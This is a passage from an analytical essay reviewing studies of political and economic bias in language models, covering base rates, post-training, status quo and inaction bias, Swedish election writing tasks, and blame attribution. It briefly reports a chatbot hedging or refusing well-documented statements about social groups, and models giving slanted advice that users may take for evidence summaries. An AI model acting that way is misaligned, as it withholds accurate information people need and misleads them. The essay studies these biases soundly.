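If this is ideological bias, it is harder to notice than the kind Rozado measures. Users can recognise "the government should raise the minimum wage" as an opinion, but they will probably take the claim that raising it doesn't reduce employment as a summary of the evidence.

### The base-rate objection

A simpler explanation for the gap is that models default to the more common answer when they have little information about a finding. Of the 878 findings, 57.7% favour intervention. When the models picked one of the two sides' signs, they picked the intervention side's at nearly the same rate, 59.5%. A model can learn from the economics literature that the intervention side is right slightly more often. If it then uses the intervention answer as its best guess, it will do better on the findings that favour intervention, even if it has no ideology.

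The arithmetic is easiest with only two possible answers. Let $t$ be the share of findings that favour intervention, $a$ the model's accuracy on those findings, and $m$ its accuracy on the rest. The model gives the intervention answer for a share $ta + (1-t)(1-m)$ of all findings. If that share equals the true share $t$, then

$$t(1-a) = (1-t)(1-m)$$

The model misses as many findings on one side as on the other. With $t$ at 57.7% and $m$ at 59.8%, $a$ is about 70.5%, close to the 70.3% that Lee and colleagues measured. The base rate alone could therefore produce the whole average gap.

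This calculation is only approximate because the real test allowed four answers. But the number of misses can be calculated directly from the accuracies, regardless of the number of answer options. The average model missed about 151 of the 507 pro-intervention findings and 149 of the 371 pro-market ones, so it made nearly as many mistakes on the smaller pro-market set.

Lee and colleagues' second measure better separates a lean from a base rate. For each model, they subtracted the number of wrong answers that pointed towards the market side from the number that pointed towards the intervention side, then divided by the model's total errors. In the two-answer case, a model that only followed the base rate would score zero. The 20 models average about +4%. With roughly 300 errors per model, that means about 12 more wrong answers towards intervention than towards the market, out of 878 questions.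 The table shows how much individual models differ.

| Model | Accuracy on pro-intervention findings | Accuracy on pro-market findings | Missed, of 507 and of 371 | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | 124 and 166 | +16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | 130 and 133 | +0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | 88 and 63 | -7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | 160 and 105 | -10.2% |

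The models don't share a single bias. GPT-5.2 has a ten-point accuracy gap but almost no lean in its errors, while Qwen 3 8B leans towards intervention by both measures. Claude Opus 4.6 looks close to neutral on accuracy alone, but it missed many more pro-intervention findings than pro-market ones, so its errors lean noticeably towards markets. Lee and colleagues also note that the newest models tend to do relatively better on pro-market findings.

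### What the difficulty matching answers

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the pro-market findings were harder. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every finding from one to five, then paired pro-market and pro-intervention findings of the same rating and field, which left 352 on each side. The gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. In a separate regression that also controlled for the sign of the effect, the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for pro-intervention findings.

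The gap remained after the findings were matched on difficulty, which is decent evidence that difficulty doesn't explain it. GPT-5 mini was shown the correct sign when it rated each finding, so it may have given higher difficulty ratings to results it wouldn't have predicted. If those were more often pro-market results, the matching would have removed some of the bias the researchers were looking for.

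The matching leaves equal numbers of findings on each side, but this doesn't answer the base-rate objection. The models receive each question separately, without the rest of the test. A model that has learned to predict that the intervention side is right 58% of the time will therefore carry that tendency into a balanced test and show a gap there too.

Comparing fields could separate the two explanations. If findings favour intervention especially often in health care but are evenly split in trade, the base rate would explain why the gap is large in health care and small in trade. If findings favour intervention about equally often in both fields, ideology becomes the more likely explanation.

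Critics of left-leaning models could reply that the economics literature is itself skewed, so a model that follows the base rate of published results inherits the skew. Lee and colleagues accept that journals may favour some questions and results over others. But the test's answer key comes from the same journals. If the journals are skewed, the test measures how well models agree with published economists, and a pro-market reader has no more reason to trust the key than the models.

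### Post-training and a single example

The study's best evidence of a real lean is a small comparison of two Alibaba base models with their post-trained versions. The base versions of Qwen 3 14B and Qwen 3 8B had accuracy gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points, but their errors hardly leaned either way (-2.0% and +1.9%), as they would in a model that only followed the base rate. After post-training, the gaps grew to 16.4 and 20.3 points, and the errors leaned towards intervention by 9.6% and 16.9%. Post-training made both models more accurate overall, but it also seems to have added a lean that the base rate doesn't explain. Two models from one company are too few to show that this is usual, and the results for Claude suggest that other companies' post-training has a different effect.

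Lee and colleagues also tested whether a single example could correct the gap. Before each question, they showed the model a solved example from a related paper, whose finding favoured either intervention or markets. On pro-intervention findings, closed models were 4.0 points more accurate after a pro-intervention example than after a pro-market one, and open models were 1.8 points more accurate. On pro-market findings, the kind of example made almost no difference on average, but it affected individual models in opposite ways. GPT-4o was 10.6 points more accurate after a pro-market example than after a pro-intervention one, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 11.2 points less accurate.

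These comparisons are rough because the different kinds of example came with different sets of questions, but they suggest that a user can't rely on one example to balance a model's answers. It would be strange if one example had a large effect, since a careful economist wouldn't change many predictions after reading one more paper on a related subject.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

A government with a fixed budget has to choose between policy levers, so a budget may reveal more about priorities than a list of recommendations does. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (May 2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany across 72 sub-categories in 12 areas. Each model produced six budgets per country, for a total of 48 across the four models.

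The models gave pensions and older people about 15% of the budget, while European governments spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. They gave housing about four times its real share and employment about twice its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models reflect actual spending less than they reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent.

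The prompts may have encouraged this. The Spanish prompt mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28%, and the German prompt mentioned housing shortages in large cities. A model that funds housing after reading about a housing crisis may only be responding to the request. But both prompts also mentioned ageing populations, and pensions still got only a third of their usual share. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also produced nearly the same budget for both countries, even though the prompts described different problems, so the descriptions can't have had much effect on their budgets.

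The list of categories probably mattered more. Seven of the 72 sub-categories were about housing and only five were about pensions and older people. The researchers asked for an amount and a justification for each category, which encourages a model to allocate some money to every one. The table compares the models' budgets with an equal split across all 72 sub-categories.

| Area | Equal split | Average of the four models | Approximate real share |
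|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9% | 15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 15.3% | 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 9.7% | 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 9.7% | 8–9% | 1–3% |
| Family and children | 8.3% | 6% | 8–10% |

The models gave housing slightly less than an equal split would have. They gave pensions and health more, as real budgets do, but not nearly enough to match those budgets. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, which is close to an equal split, while Claude gave them 25.6% in Spain. Much of the apparent preference for housing may therefore come from a tendency not to concentrate money on a few large items. Dividing pensions into 20 sub-categories and housing into two would quickly test this.

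The real shares are also not quite comparable with the models' shares. They cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, but not education, migration, justice or the environment, which the models also had to fund. Any money the models gave to those areas left a smaller share for the rest, of which pensions are the biggest item.

Even if the budgets show a preference, it isn't clearly for the state or for redistribution. The total was fixed, so no model's budget could make the state larger or smaller. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán point out that one might expect a left-leaning model to allocate more to pensions, but these models allocated far less. Public pensions are also hard to classify as redistribution, because they partly move income from rich to poor and partly return people's own contributions in old age.

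### Which outcomes models care about

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a minister or central bank governor and to say, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether to adopt a policy. The five policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had two versions, such as inflation of 2% or 5%. This gave 128 combinations per policy, or 640 scenarios. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times, for 64,000 evaluations.

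Because every outcome varied independently, Chupilkin could estimate how much each one moved the score. A forecast of higher unemployment lowered it by 15.9 points on average, more environmental harm by 14.5, and more inequality by 14.3. Financial instability lowered it by 12.7 points, high public debt by 9.0 and high inflation by 7.1. Faster growth raised it by only 2.9. He describes this as a left-of-centre pattern. When he repeated the fiscal stimulus scenarios with GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, unemployment had the largest effect on the score in every model.

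The result for unemployment is weak evidence of a political lean, because politicians of every party say they want people in work. The result for inequality is stronger evidence. The model reacted about five times as strongly to whether inequality rose or fell as to whether growth was fast or slow. But this comparison depends on the sizes of the changes. Inequality either rose or fell by two points on the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequal incomes are, while growth rose in both versions, by either 2 percentage points or 0.5. None of the policies slowed the economy, and the model might have reacted much more strongly to growth if one had.

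A preference between outcomes also doesn't show which lever a model prefers, since someone who cares about unemployment might support either public works or lower payroll taxes. The average scores for the five policies are slightly better evidence about levers, and they don't favour the state. Trade liberalisation, the most market-friendly of the five, scored highest at 64.5, against 61.1 for the fiscal stimulus. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the stimulus lower scores, 52.4 and 48.6. The differences between policies are small and the descriptions were vague, so the study is weak evidence that the models prefer markets and no better evidence that they prefer government action.

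### Where a lean could come from

The most commonly suspected cause is the training text. Rozado cites research showing that Wikipedia leans somewhat left and that journalists and academics in many Western countries do too. But he thinks these sources make up only a small part of the training data, and he doesn't draw a conclusion about what causes the base models' mild lean.

The comment on Rozado's European post suggests a narrower version of this explanation. Much of the text that contains policy recommendations comes from campaigning organisations, academics and newspaper columnists, and few libertarians write sentences that begin "We recommend that EU leaders". A base model could therefore be neutral on most subjects and still lean towards state action when asked for policy. This would explain why, in Rozado's American results, base models came out near the centre on multiple-choice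 political tests but leaned mildly left in their policy recommendations. Rozado himself suspects that the tests are unreliable for base models, which often give incoherent answers.

Post-training is the other possible cause, since chat models lean further left than base models do. Developers may not intend this. Rozado suggests that raters follow the cultural norms around them or score answers the way they think their employer wants.

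Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found early evidence that ratings can have a political lean. They studied reward models, programs that learn from ratings to score answers and that developers use to train assistants. They gave three public reward models 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Dierking and colleagues' formula shows that, with the usual method of post-training, even a small difference in score can lead to a large difference in what the assistant writes.

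To keep opinion out of the ratings, Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, with material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the small amount of political content they found. The reward models still preferred the left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The researchers checked whether a superficial feature of the wording, such as more negations in the false statements, could explain this, and found little support for the idea except in one dataset.

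The researchers couldn't say why the truth-trained models leaned left. Left-leaning statements about climate change may be closer to the scientific consensus, in which case a model that preferred them would partly be preferring the truth. That explanation works less well for labour unions, where the models also leaned left. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, so it may also have worded the left-wing positions more carefully than the right-wing ones.

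Further training can shift a model's political lean substantially. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a model chose left-wing options over right-wing ones 70% of the time before extra training on economic material. Training on right-leaning material lowered this to 42%, and training on left-leaning material raised it to 86%. Commercial models have changed too. Rozado ranked two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 as the most biased of the 20 chat models he tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most even-handed model in the Washington Post's test. The tests differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

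Tax was an exception to the pattern that Fulay and colleagues found. Reward models trained on human ratings and those trained on facts both preferred right-leaning statements about it. An assistant trained with such scores might favour unions and clean energy but tend not to recommend taxing the rich, which is how governments pay for much of their redistribution. GPT-5.5's support for higher taxes on the wealthy doesn't fit this, so OpenAI's ratings may differ from the public ratings from 2024, or another part of its training may outweigh them.

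## The view that models follow the framing and keep what exists

On the third view, a language model does not favour any particular policy lever. It recommends keeping existing arrangements, as the question describes them, unless the question steers it towards something else. If a city already makes unconditional payments to poor households, the model will advise it to continue. If the city doesn't, the model will give reasons for caution. Critics on the left and on the right could then each compile a long and accurate list of biased answers.

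This view holds that models go along with the request, so a model asked to argue for leaving the European Union will do so. It also holds that models have a *status quo bias*, which means they favour an arrangement because it already exists. These two tendencies conflict when a user asks about a radical reform. Models seem to go along with the request when the user asks for a piece of writing, and to favour the status quo when the user asks for advice.

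### The same dilemma as a new plan and an existing one

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada published the most direct test in 2026, in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the method. The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the cost in each dilemma from 1 to 100 percent in steps of one, and at each cost they wrote one version in which the plan was new and one in which it was already in place. Six chatbots each received all 4,800 prompts, which produced 28,800 answers. Another AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

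In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In a paired prompt, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping it. The effects on birds and emissions are the same in both prompts, so a chatbot that considered only those effects would have to give the same verdict on the pause both times.

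On average, the chatbots advised going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and with new ones 34% of the time. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. By contrast, the Washington Post found large differences between companies' models on political questions.

A rough way to measure the bias is to assume that a chatbot accepts every cost up to some limit and refuses every cost above it. The averages would then put the limit at 34% for a new plan and 70% for an existing one. Real answers were less regular, since the chatbot in the turbine example refused a new plan at a cost of 1%.

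Some caution about change is reasonable, because repealing a policy takes work, people have already adapted to it, and someone presumably had a reason for introducing it. Wynes himself said in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) that favouring the status quo might be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice. But to justify the whole gap, those reasons would have to be worth about 36 percentage points of cost, which seems high for a policy of pausing some turbines.

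People have the same bias. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large national sample in Ireland rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. People who read that the layout was already in place rated it higher than people who read that it was planned, and this difference affected ratings more than whether they cycled or drove. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (2026) found that Americans supported the legality of legal drugs much more than that of hypothetical drugs with matching properties, and supported the legality of illegal drugs less than that of their hypothetical matches. So chatbots may be no more attached to existing policy than the public is. Giving Wynes and colleagues' dilemmas to a sample of people would test this.

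### Why the odds ratio is 7.5

Wynes and colleagues also report that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone give a smaller figure:

$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66} \approx 4.5$$

The difference probably arises because the 7.5 compares dilemmas that are similarly easy or hard to accept, while the percentages pool easy and hard ones. For example, suppose half the dilemmas have a low cost and half have a high cost.

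| | New plan | Existing plan | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 57% | 91% | about 7.5 |
| High cost | 11% | 48% | about 7.5 |
| Average of the two | 34% | 69.5% | 4.4 |

The odds rise about 7.5-fold in each half, but only 4.4-fold when calculated from the averages, because probabilities can't exceed 100% and a large rise in odds therefore adds few percentage points to a plan that models already favor. Both figures can be correct, since the larger one describes how the odds change for a given dilemma when its framing changes, while the smaller one describes the whole collection of answers. How the researchers treated "unclear" answers could also account for part of the difference.

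DeWeerdt (2026) reports in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course than changing. This treats odds as likelihood, a mistake Peter and colleagues also made. The models advised staying the course in 70% of answers about existing plans and at most 66% of answers about new ones, or about 68% overall, roughly twice as often as they advised change.

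### Cars, recipes and heating

The policy dilemmas were part of a larger study of 54,888 prompts, and the results for everyday advice were much weaker. Vegetarian or vegan dishes made up 40% of the recipes that chatbots suggested, and heat pumps made up 21% of their suggestions for home heating. ScholarPeer reports that the researchers saw no strong sign of status quo bias in either. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric vehicle to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative.

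Chatbots also recommended electric vehicles more often to users who said they were in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to users in Canada. In both countries, they recommended electric vehicles less often than people were already buying them, according to the University of Waterloo. A status quo bias would explain this gap, but so would training data from a few years ago, when fewer people bought electric cars.

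The null results suggest that the bias depends on the prompt containing a status quo. A policy dilemma states what already exists and asks about one change to it, while a request for a dinner recipe has no obvious status quo. The council officer's question about how to reduce rough sleeping is somewhere in between. It names no lever, but the officer may mention that the city already fines people for camping, and that detail could affect the answer. Wynes and colleagues tested whether models accept a lever that the user names, not which lever they would propose, so their study supports the third view only indirectly.

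### Inaction and the answer "no"

A model could also keep what exists because it prefers inaction, or because it tends to answer "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports both tendencies.

In their first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. The models showed more omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than the people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives a policy example in which models were more likely than people to recommend leaving the law alone when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

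A second study with 474 people found that most models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant, a bias the people did not show. 404 Media illustrates this with a user who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, but also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, gave similar results.

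The three tendencies often lead to the same advice, but they can come apart. Suppose a city has temporarily banned evictions.

| Question | A model that keeps what exists | A model that prefers inaction | A model that tends to answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we repeal the ban? | No | No | No |
| Should we leave the ban in place? | Yes | Yes | No |
| The ban expires in June. Should we renew it? | Yes | No | No |
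| The ban expires in June. Should we let it lapse? | No | Yes | No |

Neither the first question nor the turbine example can distinguish between them. The staffer asks whether to introduce the pause in one prompt and whether to repeal it in the other, so a chatbot that always answered "no" would appear to have a status quo bias. The University of Waterloo describes the models as saying "yes" to 70% of the plans already in place, which a habit of answering "no" would not produce. But that could be loose wording, because the researchers sorted answers by whether they advised proceeding. Asking about renewal and expiry would be a better test. The distinction also matters in practice, because governments often introduce temporary help for poor households, and a model that prefers inaction would advise letting it end.

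The inaction bias apparently comes from post-training. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: a base model, a version trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Raters may well prefer an adviser who warns against drastic steps, since it is easier to blame an adviser for a bad action than for a missed opportunity. If the same applies to policy, it would help explain why structural remedies became rarer after post-training in Peter and colleagues' experiments. The result comes from one model family, though, and the dilemmas were mostly personal.

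Cheung and colleagues' other main result doesn't fit the third view. They gave the models nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought or donate to people in greater need. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did, even though donating money requires action. So models aren't simply passive, and they seem to have some stable preferences about outcomes. A preference for helping people in need could lead them towards redistribution when no rule or existing policy conflicts with it.

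Trivial changes to a question can also alter a model's moral judgements. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed models' answers by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". This sensitivity to labels is mainly a problem for measurement.

### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

A study of the Swedish election of September 2026 is better evidence that models go along with the request. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy proposals from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively. They gave all 24,717 prompts, in Swedish, to six models, for a total of 148,302.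 Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it or balanced.

Models told to argue for a proposal did so in 83% to 93% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 97% to 99% when told to argue against one. A single instruction was therefore enough to override nearly any default. The slightly higher rate for arguing against proposals might be a faint sign of status quo bias, since most of the proposals would change current policy.

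The neutral prompts gave a more surprising result. The table shows for how many of the 107 proposals at least half of a model's answers were one kind of text.

| Model | Supportive | Balanced | Opposed | No clear majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
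| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

No model opposed any proposal most of the time, though the list included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO. A model that simply defended existing arrangements would have opposed at least those two.

The difference from Wynes and colleagues' results probably comes from the type of request. One of the "neutral" prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which isn't very neutral because it assumes there is a case to make. Wynes and colleagues asked what the user should do. So a council officer who asks a model for a memo on why the city should ban tents in parks will probably get a good one, and could easily mistake it for advice. An officer who asks whether to introduce a ban may get a warning instead.

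The texts from the five models other than Grok gave about equal support, on average, to two proposals from opposite sides of a political dispute, which shows how far models go along with the wording. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act.

Grok instead took a consistent position, scoring −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repeal. It was also more supportive than the others of deporting people with dual citizenship (+1.55 against +0.68) and of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03). In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Elon Musk's stated wish that Grok should be closer to his own views.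 If she is right, a developer can give a model stable preferences, and language models don't inevitably go along with the wording.

### What being near the middle means

Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that the models tend to land near the centre of Swedish politics. They do on the study's measure, but a model can land there because it shares the views of moderate parties, because it avoids taking sides, or because it supports left-wing and right-wing proposals alike. The researchers scored each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal and averaged the distance between the party's scores and the model's. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its average distance from every party would be between 1 and 2. The measured distances were all between 1.45 and 1.92.

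All six models were nominally closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but Grok was almost equally close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties were statistically significant after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They also had not finished checking the AI judge's labels against human ones.

The comparison with the United States is more useful. In a similar study there, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the political context matters, because Sweden has higher taxes and more social welfare. Models may adapt their answers to the country, as they did when they recommended more electric cars to Norwegians. Or they may give the same answers everywhere, which are left of centre in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. Only the first explanation supports the third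 view. Putting the same proposals to the same models in both countries would distinguish between the two.

The prompts also lacked the conversation history that ordinary users accumulate. Kunkel and colleagues found that models' answers shift towards a user's stated ideology. A campaigner and a landlord who have each used the same chatbot for months may therefore get different defaults without knowing it.

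### How one bias protects different levers

A status quo bias has no fixed political direction. Sweden pays a child allowance to nearly all families, while the United States has no universal equivalent. Suppose that Wynes and colleagues' averages applied to this policy. If 100 Swedish officials asked a model whether to continue the allowance, it would tell 70 of them to keep it. If 100 American officials asked whether to introduce one, it would tell 34 of them to go ahead. The bias would support redistribution in Sweden and oppose it in the United States, so someone who tested the model in only one country would mistake the bias for a view on redistribution.

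The same can happen within a single country. Sweden lets the owners of independent schools make a profit, which is an unusually market-friendly policy. A model with a status quo bias would tend to defend both the profits and the child allowance, annoying the Swedish left on the first and the right on the second. It would also tend to defend fines for rough sleepers in a city that already has them, and social housing in a city that has a large stock of it.

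A government that introduces a policy just before officials start consulting models about it therefore gains an advantage unrelated to the policy's merits. Whoever writes the prompt has a similar advantage, because the status quo is often unclear. If a rent subsidy expires in June, an official can describe an extension as continuing the subsidy or as new spending. If a user doesn't mention existing policy, the model has to rely on its training data, which may describe another country or an earlier year.

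Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. Judging by the Swedish results, this would probably work, since models nearly always argue the side they are given. But the user has to suspect a bias first, and a model that argues well for change wouldn't necessarily recommend it.

### What the view explains about the other two

The third view explains fairly well why models neglect structural change. Landlord reform and most of what Peter and colleagues count as socio-political approaches would upset existing arrangements much more than adding solar panels to a grid would. The view also fits the older chatbots' incremental climate answers and the modest carbon prices in Kunkel and colleagues' survey.

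A preference for existing policies can't explain why universal basic income became more common in models' answers after post-training, because hardly any government pays one. The prompts that asked for a guaranteed income might explain it, if models go along with the request. The fall in answers proposing nuclear power is also hard to explain by a preference for existing policies, because many countries already have nuclear plants.

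The framing also explains only part of Rozado's results. He asked how a country could refine its policies, which invites modest reforms, and the models proposed modest reforms. But relaxing planning rules is as modest a reform as rent control, so a status quo bias doesn't explain why most models preferred the left-leaning options. Nor does it explain GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer health system, which would be an enormous change for the United States.

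In the social budgets for Spain and Germany, the models gave pensions less than half of their real share. This may be weaker evidence against the third view than it appears, because the models had to divide the whole budget rather than change the current one. If the bias depends on what the question presents as already in place, they had little to preserve. Giving them last year's budget and asking for a revision would test this. The third view predicts that pensions would then stay near 40%.

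Lee and colleagues' results are mostly outside the scope of this view because they concern the effects of policies, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, rather than whether to keep or repeal them. Their test of solved examples counts slightly against the idea that models follow any cue, since a pro-market example made some models more accurate on pro-market findings and others less accurate.

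## Whether models blame individuals and turn to enforcement

None of the three views makes a clear prediction about enforcement. A ban on tents in parks, for example, is a state intervention that many cities already have, and enforcing it with cameras adds a technical fix. But fines and arrests can do much more harm than a useless app, so a model that proposed them too readily would be a more serious problem than one that proposed technical fixes too readily.

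A model could recommend enforcement because of how it explains a problem. If it attributes rough sleeping to the choices of rough sleepers, penalties for sleeping rough look like a sensible remedy.

### Blame, punishment and help

How people explain a problem is linked to the remedy they favour. The psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that this depends mainly on whether they think the person could have controlled the cause. People who think a man lost his home through laziness tend to feel angry and favour penalties, or at least no help. Those who think he lost it through illness tend to feel sympathy and favour aid. Laziness and illness are both facts about the individual, so not every individual explanation leads to blame.

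The way a problem is presented can change how people explain it. In the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed Americans television news reports about poverty. Viewers who saw a report about one poor person were more likely to hold poor people responsible, while viewers who saw a report about poverty as a national trend were more likely to hold society responsible. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot about the man sleeping in the doorway is also presenting the problem through one person.

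Models may not link causes to remedies the way people do. Post-training usually teaches an assistant to sound kind, so a model could blame people for their poverty and still recommend helping them.

### How models explain success and failure

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested how three open models explain what happens to people. A typical prompt described someone who had failed a programming class, and the model chose between four explanations: low effort, low ability, a difficult task or bad luck. The roughly 140,000 prompts covered ten areas of life, including education, work and economics, and varied the person's gender, race, religion and nationality. The researchers summarised the answers as

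$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an explanation. The score is 1 if the model attributes the outcome entirely to the person and −1 if it attributes it entirely to circumstances.

When a prompt described one person, the models tended to credit people for their successes and attribute their failures to circumstances. Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest model, explained both success and failure mostly by difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort. When a prompt described two people who had both failed, all three models shifted towards blaming them. Adding a second person gives no new reason to think the first was lazy, so these explanations aren't very stable.

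Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some of their results don't fit this conclusion well. For example, the models often attributed failures by French, German and Japanese people to the people themselves, and they explained outcomes for both White and Black men mostly by circumstances.

A bigger problem for predicting policy advice is that the score adds effort and ability together. Suppose one model explains a failure by low effort with a probability of 60% and by low ability with a probability of 10%, and another model reverses the two figures. Both score 0.4. If Weiner is right, blaming low effort makes punishment more likely, while blaming low ability makes help more likely. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse whether causes were controllable. Failing a class is also very different from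 losing a home, so the results may not carry over to social problems.

A model can weaken a structural diagnosis without blaming anybody. *How should AI talk about us?* (Zhu, 2026) found that ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, inconsistently hedged or refused general statements about social groups, even well-documented ones, such as that women are more likely to be attacked when walking alone at night. A reply that stresses how much women's experiences differ would be true, but it would hide a pattern that a city needs to know about before deciding on better lighting or later buses. The same habit could turn an answer about who becomes homeless into a list of individual stories.

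### When a poor person breaks a rule

Two studies of older models address blame more directly. *Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,000 dilemmas in which a poor person breaks a rule, then expanded the set to 3,000 by swapping in synonyms. In one, a homeless man takes shelter in a bookstore during a winter storm and the owner calls the police. The model had to choose which of the two was in the wrong.

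GPT-4 sided with the poor person in 157 of the 3,000 cases, or 5%. Four people also judged the original 1,000 cases. The two from rich families sided with the poor person in 47% of cases, and the two from poor families in 36%. Yi-6B, a much smaller model, sided with the poor person in 63% of cases, but its answers matched the human ones hardly better than chance, so its high rate may be noise rather than a tendency to favor the poor.

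The question is a poor test of whether a model favors punishment, even though GPT-4 looks harsh here. GPT-4 may only have answered a question about who broke the law. A shop manager who reports a theft hasn't obviously done anything wrong. Someone can blame the thief and still want the court to be lenient and the city to make sure the thief's children get fed.

A study of GPT-4o suggests a similar explanation. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had influenced the judges. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, so GPT-4o arguably decided the case better than the judges did.

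A policy adviser's job is different because it includes asking whether the rule is any good. A model that treated existing rules as settled would show the status quo bias that Wynes and colleagues found, rather than a general tendency to favor enforcement.

### A benchmark on homelessness

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' choices with those of people who work on homelessness. Its benchmark has 170 scenarios, with 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten with no particular city. Each describes a dilemma for a non-profit organisation and offers four policies. In the first Barcelona scenario, the organisation must recommend how to spend €24 million of European recovery money. It can choose small container homes, permanent flats with individual support, rent vouchers with job coaching, or a community land trust with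 cooperative apartments.

The researchers consulted experts and wrote one scenario about Barcelona by hand as a template. GPT-4.1 then generated scenarios for each city, which the researchers and experts reviewed. The policies are based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges a society by what its people can do and be, such as living in good health, planning their own lives and belonging to a community. Every policy option is meant to restore at least one of these capabilities.

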